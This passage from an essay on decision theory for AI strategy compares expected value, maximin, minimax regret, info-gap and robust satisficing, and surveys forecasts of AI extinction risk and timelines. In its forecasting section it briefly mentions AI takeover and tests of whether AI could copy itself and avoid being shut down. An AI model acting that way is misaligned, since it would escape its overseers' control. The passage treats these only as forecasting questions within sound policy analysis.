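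Even in a simplified form, the example table does not meet the general theorem's conditions. Suppose the only uncertain number is the correct weight for the long-leaning forecast in a blend of the two forecasts. A higher weight makes the push worse and the build better, so the options do not improve or worsen together. If the planner estimates the weight at 40% and r is 55, the push meets the requirement up to a weight of about 47%, and the build meets it down to about 34%. The push can therefore withstand an error of about 7 percentage points and the build an error of about 6, so the push is more robust. But if the true weight is more likely to be above 47% than below 34%, the build is more likely to succeed. Most disagreements about AI strategy also involve options that the same surprise would affect in opposite ways.

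Coherence is also hard to check, because it relates the error sets to probabilities that the planner does not know. Ben-Haim answers that people need not check it, because those whose error sets happen to be coherent will succeed more often, so competition and learning will favour coherent sets over time. That could work for foraging animals, or for investors who make thousands of trades. But transformative AI will arrive only once, so its planners will have no earlier rounds in which the worse methods could have failed.

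Ben-Haim himself says that a more robust action need not be more likely to succeed, and he cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that proxy theorems need very strict conditions. Even where such a theorem holds, it concerns only the chance of reaching r, so the option most likely to reach r could still do the most harm when it misses.

### Info-gap work on AI strategy

Nobody appears to have published an info-gap analysis of AI strategy. Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Theory* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the University of Denver, applies the innovation dilemma to public policy, but its worked example is agricultural technology. Research on AI policy under deep uncertainty has mostly drawn on RDM, as Mengesha does. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) comes closest. It collects methods that practitioners in many fields use when they cannot forecast outcomes,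 including ways of making a system more robust or quicker to react. It suggests that these methods could be particularly valuable for AI risks, but does not work through an AI decision.

A numerical info-gap study would face the same obstacle as an RDM study, the lack of a credible model linking AI policies to results. Info-gap needs less computing because it starts from one estimate instead of thousands of simulated futures, but this also makes it more vulnerable to a bad estimate. Ben-Haim says the model can be qualitative. A company deciding whether to rely on AI systems for safety research could name the results it must have, such as catching dangerous behaviour before release. It could then list the assumptions each plan depends on and ask how wrong each could be before the plan failed to achieve those results.

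## Can probabilities about AI be trusted enough to act on?

Expected value requires a probability for every scenario, and info-gap requires a best estimate. Maximin appeals mostly to people who think they have neither. Much of the disagreement between defenders of these rules is therefore about how good the available probabilities are.

The most disputed number is the chance that AI destroys humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%, while a panel of experts gave much lower figures for a catastrophe related to AI, 0.3% by 2030 and rising to 2% by 2050. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, but a government would probably act very differently depending on which it believed.

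### The case against using them

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates. Its argument starts from the principle that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain where the number came from.

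Some critics argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with some physics to estimate how often a huge one should occur, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, was 0.38%.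 The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group moved much.

When people can't check a forecaster's judgement, they often trust it because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

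Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first method. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about AI disasters, and skill at forecasting elections or epidemics might not carry over to them.

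Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety or take up forecasting. They set aside possible underestimates because they think those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for public debate, but a planner needs to know about errors in both directions to choose well.

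They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to private organisations using them. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. This last claim is itself a prediction about unprecedented events. Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible also means that the lowest risk estimate alone can rule it out. In the example table, the slowdown fails this test because the split does better in both tractable scenarios, and the slowdown would still fail if alignment were 90% likely to be hard.

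### Building an estimate from parts

Tokson replies that the principle about reasonable rejection would invalidate many existing laws, and that experts are not inventing their numbers. Experts can break extinction into steps that have precedents. The probability of extinction is then the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans in general, times the chance that such an AI would be misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned one would wipe us out. For the last step, he notes that species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

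The precedents show that each step is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Humans have wiped out many species and left many others alive, so the estimate depends on which species' situations resemble ours, and every step involves the same problem of choosing comparable cases. Multiplying the probabilities also increases the relative uncertainty. If the three chances were 50% to 90%, 10% to 50%, and 10% to 50% (invented figures), their product could be anywhere from 0.5% to 22.5%.

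Breaking the estimate into steps is more useful for finding where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that by then AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

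The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Almost none of the gap between them came from doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive this century.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

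Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how large the errors can be. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

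Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, was too fast on most of the numbers that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised that to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This matters for the example because "early" there refers to AI's effects on the world. Someone who expected much slower progress on mathematics tests than occurred might still be roughly right about when the economy will change.

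The 2022 tournament gives a more formal test, because 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters' larger errors on these questions count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasting specialists deserve more trust than AI experts, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of expecting too little change.

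Forecasters have since become a little bolder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, covers a panel that answers questions about AI every month. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

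The same survey asked experts to forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours. The panel had again underestimated short-run progress, which is some reason to think its longer forecasts are too slow as well.

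Other forecasters have moved much further. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought AI would probably gain this ability in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, gives an example of how much wording matters. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

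### From benchmarks to takeover

These results suggest that people can forecast some aspects of AI progress roughly correctly, and that those who relied on slow trends should move their timelines earlier. Todd also identified why his own forecasts had been too slow. For example, he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

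Forecasters of takeover or alignment failure get no such feedback. The best evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to these questions comes from the 2022 tournament, where people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks. This is weak evidence, since there were only 38 questions and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. But it means nobody can yet settle the dispute about extinction by appealing to the more accurate forecasters' estimates.

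The project with the two groups of 11 supports the same conclusion. The groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability mattered little to either side. A sceptic can accept all of Todd's results and still think a very capable AI would be easy to control.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, but this changes the estimate only for someone who already has a view on how much time the problem needs. A planner using the example table can therefore be fairly confident about a range for early arrival, but should be much less confident about the split between tractable and hard.

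### Break-even analysis

A planner may know the range a probability falls in but not where in that range it lies. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. He suggests working out the point at which a policy breaks even, then checking whether the whole range falls on one side of it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead and doesn't need a better estimate.

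By the same reasoning, the dispute over extinction risk matters for some decisions but not others. A precaution worth taking once the risk reaches 0.1% is justified by both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. A precaution worth taking only above 5% is justified by the worried group's estimate alone.

Break-even analysis can compare the slowdown with the split in the example table. The slowdown is better by at most 15 points if alignment is hard, and worse by at least 20 if alignment is tractable. So even if AI is certain to come early, the slowdown has the higher expected value only if the chance that alignment is hard is above 20/35, or about 57%. If AI is certain to come late, that chance must be above 30/35, or about 86%.

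A planner who is sure that the chance is below 57% can reject the slowdown without a more exact figure. Both forecasts in the example, 30% and 40%, are well below that. But some people in AI safety would put the chance well above 57%, and little in the forecasting record could show they are wrong.

### Mixing the two forecasts

Planners who can't choose between two forecasts can give each a weight and combine them. Let t be the weight on the long-leaning forecast, so that t = 0 is the short-leaning forecast and t = 1 is the long-leaning one. The expected values are

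- push: 62 − 15t
- build: 50 + 14.5t
- split: 60.5
- slowdown: 48 − 0.5t

| Weight on the long-leaning forecast | Push | Build | Split | Slowdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 50 | 60.5 | 48 | Push |
| 25% | 58.3 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 47.9 | Split |
| 50% | 54.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 47.8 | Split |
| 75% | 50.8 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 47.6 | Build |
| 100% | 47 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 | Build |

As in the RDM example, the choice changes from the push to the split at t = 10%, and from the split to the build at about 72%. In terms of timelines, the planner should choose the push if the chance of early arrival is above 66%, the build if it is below about 41%, and the split in between.

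With equal weight on the two forecasts, the split leads by more than three points. Someone impressed by Todd's results might raise the weight on the short-leaning forecast to 80% and would still choose the split. The split also loses little if the weight is wrong. It is 1.5 points behind the best option if all the weight belongs on one forecast and 4 points behind if it all belongs on the other, while the push could be 17.5 points behind and the build 12. Rough probabilities are therefore good enough to act on in this case.

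That result depends on the two forecasts nearly agreeing about alignment. Mixing them covers a wide range of views on timelines, where there is a record to learn from, but a very narrow range on alignment, the question that divides people most.

### Keeping the whole set

A planner who has no basis for weighting two forecasts can keep both, along with every mixture of them, as a set. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to do this, because adopting one expert's forecast, however wide, would leave that disagreement out. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for only about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

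The planner then needs a rule for choosing with a set of forecasts. The most permissive common rule is maximality, which rejects an option only if the same rival has a higher expected value under every forecast in the set. In the example, it rejects the slowdown, because the split is at least 12.5 points better under every forecast. It allows the push, the build and the split, because each beats each of the others under at least one forecast. A planner who wants a single answer can instead choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the set, which is the split, as the discussion of maximin showed.

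Both rules depend heavily on which forecasts the planner includes. Suppose a third adviser joins, with invented probabilities of 0.2 for early and tractable, 0.6 for early and hard, and 0.1 for each late scenario. Under this forecast, the expected values are 37 for the push, 28 for the build, 36 for the split and 38.5 for the slowdown. Maximality now allows all four options. Maximising the lowest expected value now favours the slowdown instead of the split, because the new forecast gives every option its lowest expected value and therefore determines the choice alone. A planner who gave the three forecasts equal weight would still choose the split, which has an average expected value of 52.3, compared with 48.7 for the push.

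Real AI policies can be harder to rank than this, because people often don't know whether a policy helps or harms. Suppose a research grant would certainly lower the risk of a takeover by 2 in 10,000, but its results would also help companies build powerful AI sooner, which would raise the risk by between 1 and 4 in 10,000. The net effect lies between a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and an increase of 2 in 10,000, so maximality allows the planner to make the grant or do nothing. Both options would still be allowed if the grant lowered the risk by another 0.5 in 10,000, because the range would still include both benefit and harm.

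If most work on AI strategy has side effects like these, imprecise probabilities leave most of it unranked, even against doing nothing. Maximality permits action as readily as inaction, so Greenblatt's complaint that wide intervals lead to paralysis is not quite right here. But the rule gives little help to a funder choosing among ten grants if it permits making any of them or none.

Looking for evidence that narrows the range of 1 to 4 is better than ignoring the effects whose direction nobody knows. Ignoring them would mean making the grant because of its certain benefit, but this treats the unknown effects as zero, a precise estimate that is inconsistent with the range. A planner who finds that similar research has seldom sped up AI development might instead lower the upper limit from 4 to below 2, and the grant would then be better than doing nothing under every forecast. Where no such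 evidence exists, the choice between making a precise guess and leaving the options unranked is largely the old dispute between Broome and his critics.

### What evidence would help

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do very little to settle which forecast is right. The worried group's 20% implies an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without one, and the sceptics' 0.12% implies a 99.88% chance. A safe arrival in 2100 would therefore favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by more than 160 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

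Planners would learn more from tests of dangerous behaviour. One of the strongest questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would show by 2030 that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were unimpressed by theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of further progress produced none. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The worried group cared more about results in alignment research, and the sceptics more about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power, so evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

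Forecasters could also build a track record on questions closer to the ones that matter, such as how the next generation of models will do on alignment tests. Strategists particularly need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of a result if a government or company takes a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which makes it inexpensive to get forecasts on thousands of such questions. How far that skill carries over to conditional questions is still unknown.

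Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners meanwhile use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and agree in advance on which events would make them revise their plans. One such event is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. This approach requires much less trust in the probabilities, but it requires time to react. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, three years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers.

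## Do rules without probabilities bring them back in?

Planners who think nobody can give trustworthy probabilities for AI often turn to maximin, minimax regret or robust satisficing. Defenders of expected value reply that these planners still use probabilities implicitly. If so, distrust of forecasts is a poor reason to abandon expected value, because unstated probabilities are harder to check.

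### Implied odds

The simplest argument that these rules bring probabilities back in relies only on what a planner chooses. Each option in the example table has the highest expected value under some forecast. The push ranks first under the short-leaning forecast and the build under the long-leaning one. If all four scenarios are equally likely, the split ranks first with 52.5, against 51.25 for the build and 45 each for the push and the slowdown. A planner who picks the split by minimax regret therefore makes the same choice as someone who maximizes expected value and believes the scenarios are equally likely.

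The slowdown, which maximin picks, needs a much gloomier forecast. Let q be the probability that AI comes early and alignment is hard, and suppose the other three scenarios keep the proportions they have in the short-leaning forecast (5 to 2 to 1). The expected values are then

- push: 72.5 − 52.5q
- build: 61.25 − 56.25q
- split: 71.9 − 56.9q
- slowdown: 52.5 − 22.5q

The slowdown has a higher expected value than the split once q, the probability of early arrival with hard alignment, exceeds about 56%. It has a higher expected value than the push, and so the highest overall, only once q exceeds two-thirds. In the short-leaning forecast, q is 20%.

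Some other forecasts favour the slowdown at a lower q, but they all make hard alignment at least 64% likely. This follows from adding 2.5 times the slowdown's lead over the split to its lead over the push. The total is −85 in both tractable scenarios and 47.5 in both hard ones. If a forecast favours the slowdown, both leads are positive on average, so the total must be too, which requires the chance of hard alignment to be above 85/132.5, or about 64%. A critic can fairly ask a maximin planner who picks the slowdown whether they think alignment is that likely to be hard.

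The planner can reasonably answer no. The imagined discovery, which helped every option equally, changed the maximin choice from the slowdown to the build, but it would not change how the options rank by expected value, whatever the forecast. So no single forecast can make the slowdown uniquely best before the discovery and the build uniquely best after it. If the implied odds were the planner's beliefs, those beliefs would have changed even though the planner had learned nothing about which scenario was likelier.

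Sniedovich describes maximin as turning uncertainty into certainty by assuming that nature will always produce the worst state for whatever option the planner chooses. But the push has a different worst scenario from the other three options, and nobody could believe that both scenarios were certain.

Sometimes no set of probabilities would make expected value pick the same option. Suppose the split's payoffs were only 69, 12, 74 and 34. No other option would dominate it, and minimax regret would still pick it, with a largest regret of 26. But its payoff in every scenario would be slightly below the midpoint between the push and the build, so under any forecast at least one of those two would have a higher expected value. The critic can call the choice a mistake, since tossing a coin between the push and the build would do better on average in every scenario, but this doesn't show that the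 planner had a hidden forecast.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) examine the general arguments that people who don't act on probabilities will end up worse off than they could be. They point out that these arguments show only that an observer must be able to describe a person's behaviour as if it came from some set of probabilities. The arguments don't require the person to write down or calculate with any probabilities, and they don't establish which probabilities the behaviour should fit. Implied odds are therefore a useful way to check a choice, but weak evidence of what the planner believes.

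### Counting scenarios and forecasts

The charge is stronger against robust satisficing, because using this rule requires judging that one option does well enough in "more" futures than another. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to a 1972 paper by Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans it left open. Rosenhead and his colleagues themselves noted that using this measure is equivalent to assuming equal odds and maximising expected value, with acceptable results worth 1 and all others worth 0.

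The same holds for counting scenarios in the example. The build reaches a payoff of 50 in three of the four scenarios, which gives it a 75% chance of success if the scenarios are equally likely.

This is often harmless. At each of the thresholds where one option won outright (30 for the slowdown, 50 for the build and 75 for the split), the winner passed in every scenario where any rival did. It was therefore at least as likely to pass as any rival under every forecast, and the planner didn't need to assume equal odds to prefer it.

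Counting the scenarios in which each option passes amounts to treating those scenarios as equally likely, which matters when options pass in different ones. At a threshold of 80, the push passes only if AI comes early and alignment is tractable, while the build and the split pass only if AI comes late and alignment is tractable. Each option passes in one scenario, so they tie. But under the short-leaning forecast, the push has a 50% chance of passing and the other two have 20% each, while under the long-leaning forecast, the push has 20% and the other two have 40% each.

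Starr's domain criterion picks the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of possible forecasts. Starr thought that relying on equal odds made the choice too sensitive to one particular set of probabilities, so he treated every possible set as equally likely. In the example, the build has the highest expected value under about 42% of possible forecasts, the split under 28%, the push under 17% and the slowdown under 12%, so the criterion picks the build.

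Savage objected to using probabilities of probabilities like this. Someone who gives each forecast a probability can average the forecasts, and the average is itself a forecast. If a planner thinks the short-leaning and long-leaning forecasts are equally likely to be right, and those forecasts put the chance of early arrival with hard alignment at 20% and 10%, the planner's own probability should be 15%. Averaging all of Starr's forecasts gives each scenario a probability of one quarter, and with those odds the split has a higher expected value than the build or any other option. Starr's planner therefore has a precise forecast after all, but doesn't choose the option with the highest expected value under it. Adding a third layer of probabilities doesn't help, because the planner can average those too.

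Mogensen and Thorstad suggest how planners could count forecasts without treating the counts as probabilities. A share of a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is the true one. If forests cover 60% of a country, for example, 60% is not a probability until someone picks a spot at random. On one common view of imprecise probabilities, the evidence supports only the whole set of forecasts, so no single forecast is the correct one. Saying that the split is acceptable on most of the forecasts then describes the set and doesn't imply how likely any forecast is to be right.

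Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is. RDM's supporters often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that the set contains a correct forecast. The planner also still has to choose how to measure the committee. If the planner spreads its members evenly by the weight on the long-leaning forecast, as before, 28% favour the build and 10% favour the push. If the planner spreads them evenly by the odds of early arrival instead, from 7:3 down to 3:7, about 65% favour the split, 21% the push and 14% the build. The split still leads, but the push has overtaken the build only because the planner changed the measure.

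The reply does not work when planners count scenarios, as most RDM studies do. Exactly one scenario will turn out to be real, so equal weights on the scenarios are very hard to distinguish from probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the objection is "harder to evade" here. An RDM user can still avoid it by treating the count as a description of where each plan fails and giving other reasons for the final choice.

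### Dividing the scenarios

Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely an analyst divides the future into scenarios. Suppose the threshold is 80 and the analyst splits the early and tractable scenario in two, according to whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, with every option having the same payoffs in both halves. The push then meets the threshold in two scenarios, and the build and the split in one each, so the push ranks first. If the analyst had divided the late and tractable scenario instead, the build and the split would have tied for first.

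Assuming equal odds has the same weakness. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options. The first pays 8 in one state and 2 in another, while the second pays 1 and 7. With equal odds, the first option has the higher average payoff, 5 to 4. If the second state is counted as two states with the same payoffs, the second option is ahead, 5 to 4. Equal odds are sometimes impossible to assign. Sniedovich notes that nobody can spread probability evenly over all the real numbers, and a planner who sets no latest possible date for transformative AI has a similar problem.

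The game theorist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to equal odds, since a planner who knows nothing about the states has no reason to treat duplicates as separate, equally likely possibilities. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all pass his test because copying a scenario doesn't change any option's best payoff, worst payoff or largest regret, but they have other drawbacks.

### Milnor's axioms

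In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared rules for choosing without probabilities by which conditions each rule satisfies and which it gives up. The table below states those conditions in plain words and adds a stricter form of dominance. The last column applies the conditions to a rule that counts the scenarios in which an option reaches a fixed payoff.

| Condition | Equal odds | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Counting |
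|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: the rule ranks every option on a list, without cycles | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Symmetry: relabelling options or scenarios changes nothing | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Weak dominance: an option that is better in every scenario ranks higher | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Strong dominance: an option that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
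| Continuity: tiny changes in payoffs cannot suddenly reverse a ranking | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Extra options: a new option does not reorder the old ones | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
| Duplicate scenarios: copying a scenario changes nothing | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Equal bonus: adding the same amount to every option in one scenario changes nothing | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |
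| Mixing: an even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |

The counting rule does worst, largely because it ignores how far a payoff is above or below the threshold. The equal-odds rule breaks only one condition, which gives some support to guessing probabilities rather than doing without them.

These conditions can also single out a rule. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) sets out the three steps of Milnor's proof for maximin. First, symmetry and the condition on extra options imply that only an option's payoffs matter, not which scenarios they occur in. Second, weak dominance and the condition on duplicates eliminate all but the best and worst payoffs. Third, the mixing condition eliminates the best payoff, which excludes the Hurwicz rule and leaves maximin.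 Someone who dislikes maximin has to reject at least one of these conditions, and the duplicates condition is a natural candidate because it helps eliminate the middle payoffs.

Puppe and Schlag found that the proof also assumes that the ranges of possible payoffs in different scenarios overlap. If every possible payoff in a bad state is lower than every possible payoff in a good state, a rule that completely ignores the bad state satisfies Milnor's axioms as well as maximin does. In the example table, no option scores above 30 when AI comes early and alignment is hard, and none scores below 50 when alignment is tractable. If no other payoffs were possible, the required overlap would be missing, so Puppe and Schlag's version of the proof would not support maximin here. Adding the emergency halt (20, 60, 10 and 20) to the options would restore the overlap.

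No rule for choosing without probabilities can meet all the conditions in the table. Gustafsson proves this using only five of them: order, symmetry, strong dominance, extra options and duplicate scenarios.

1. Option A pays 2 and 1 in two scenarios, and option B pays 1 and 2. By symmetry, they are equally good.
2. Copy the second scenario. A now pays 2, 1 and 1, and B pays 1, 2 and 2. By the condition on duplicates, they are still equally good.
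3. Add option C, which pays 2, 2 and 1. By the condition on extra options, A and B remain equally good.
4. C has the same payoffs as B with the first and third scenarios swapped, so by symmetry B and C are equally good.
5. A and C must therefore be equally good. But C is never worse than A and is better in the second scenario, so strong dominance ranks C higher.

Planners who have probabilities avoid the contradiction. If the original two scenarios are equally likely, copying the second splits its 50% into two scenarios of 25% each. The first scenario is then more likely than the third, so step 4 fails. C has an expected value of 1.75, while A and B have 1.5 each.

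Gustafsson argues that symmetry doesn't assume equal odds from the start, because maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all satisfy it, and because acting as if the odds were equal in one simple case doesn't commit anyone to equal odds in general. This is right, but symmetry still prevents a planner from using any evidence that early arrival is likelier than late arrival.

Planners might instead give up the condition on duplicates and weight every payoff by its rank, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes. The paper derives this rule from six axioms, but one of them restricts the weights more than Pettigrew seems to intend. It requires that adding equally good options to equally good options gives equally good totals. Payoffs of 1 and 0 are as good as 0 and 1, because only rank matters. Adding 1 and 0 to each gives totals of 2 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second.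 These totals are equally good only if the best and worst payoffs have equal weight, so anyone who accepts all six axioms again treats the outcomes as equally likely. A planner who wants extra weight on the worst payoff has to reject the axiom about adding options.

### Which scenarios make the list

Rules that use extreme payoffs need a way to exclude far-fetched scenarios. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The plane might crash, so maximin recommends the dull job. A sensible defender of maximin will exclude the crash as too unlikely to count, which is a judgement about probability.

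AI planners face the same problem. Suppose someone adds a fifth scenario in which governments are so hostile that any attempt at a slowdown starts a war. The slowdown scores 0 in this scenario and the other options score 40, so maximin now picks the split. Minimax regret is just as sensitive to added scenarios. It stops picking the split if someone adds a scenario in which the slowdown is the best option and beats the split by 50 points.

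A fixed cut-off also makes the choice sensitive to small differences in probability and to how scenarios are divided. If the planner ignores scenarios with a probability below 1%, one at 1.1% can decide the choice, while one at 0.9% has no effect. Dividing a 1.5% scenario into two equally likely parts removes it from consideration, because each part has a probability of only 0.75%. Info-gap avoids fixing a cut-off in advance, but the planner still has to say which errors are equally large.

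Manski suggests a better way to draw up the list, by keeping every state that is consistent with the data and with credible assumptions. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers answer yes to a question, 30 answer no and 10 don't reply. The share who would say yes is between 60% and 70%, so we can exclude 80% without using probabilities. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 10 who didn't reply.

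This works well for surveys, where the data rule out many possibilities. Evidence from present AI systems rules out very few scenarios about far more capable ones, so planners have to rely mostly on assumptions to narrow the range. Deciding whether an assumption is credible enough is close to judging how probable it is. But judging that a scenario is too plausible to ignore is much easier than judging whether its probability is 5% or 40%. Planners who use maximin or minimax regret need some judgements of likelihood, but far fewer than expected value requires.

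### Expected value and the unforeseen

Expected value handles duplicates and remote possibilities better, since dividing a scenario also divides its probability and an unlikely disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. But the planner needs some basis for choosing the probabilities. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that wanting to do well is compatible with a very wide range of beliefs, so people also need principles such as giving equal probability to possibilities they can't tell apart, or preferring simpler theories. The first principle makes the result depend again on how scenarios are divided. Manski rejects the second because he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A planner who uses either principle to form Broome's best guesses makes the same kind of arbitrary choice that critics find in the other rules.

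Expected value also covers only the scenarios on the list. The planner can add one called "something else", but then has to guess the payoffs in a future that nobody has described. Under the short-leaning forecast, the push beats the split by 1.5 points. If the planner gives 10% to "something else" and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, the push keeps its lead only if the split's advantage in "something else" is less than 13.5 points.

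Decision theorists call this problem unawareness. RDM at least prompts people to look for futures and strategies they have overlooked. Mogensen and Thorstad also mention a possible argument for robust satisficing itself, though they are unsure whether to endorse it. The argument is that options that do well in many known scenarios are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. This is plausible when the surprise resembles a known scenario. It is less convincing for the slowdown, which meets a threshold of 30 in all four known scenarios but could collapse for some unforeseen reason.

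## When the choice of rule changes the AI policy

The choice of decision rule matters in practice only if different rules lead to different policies. One way to test this is to apply several rules to the same problem, as researchers have done for lakes, rivers and the climate, though apparently not for AI.

### Several rules on one problem

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a town beside a clear lake. Allowing more pollution helps the town's economy grow, but past some unknown concentration the lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently. They compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary approach, and three kinds of robust strategy. The first gives up some performance under the best estimate so that errors in that estimate matter less, the second does well enough across many futures, and the third keeps options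 open. All three led to similar choices. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be better than the one that maximizes expected utility when uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has enough options.

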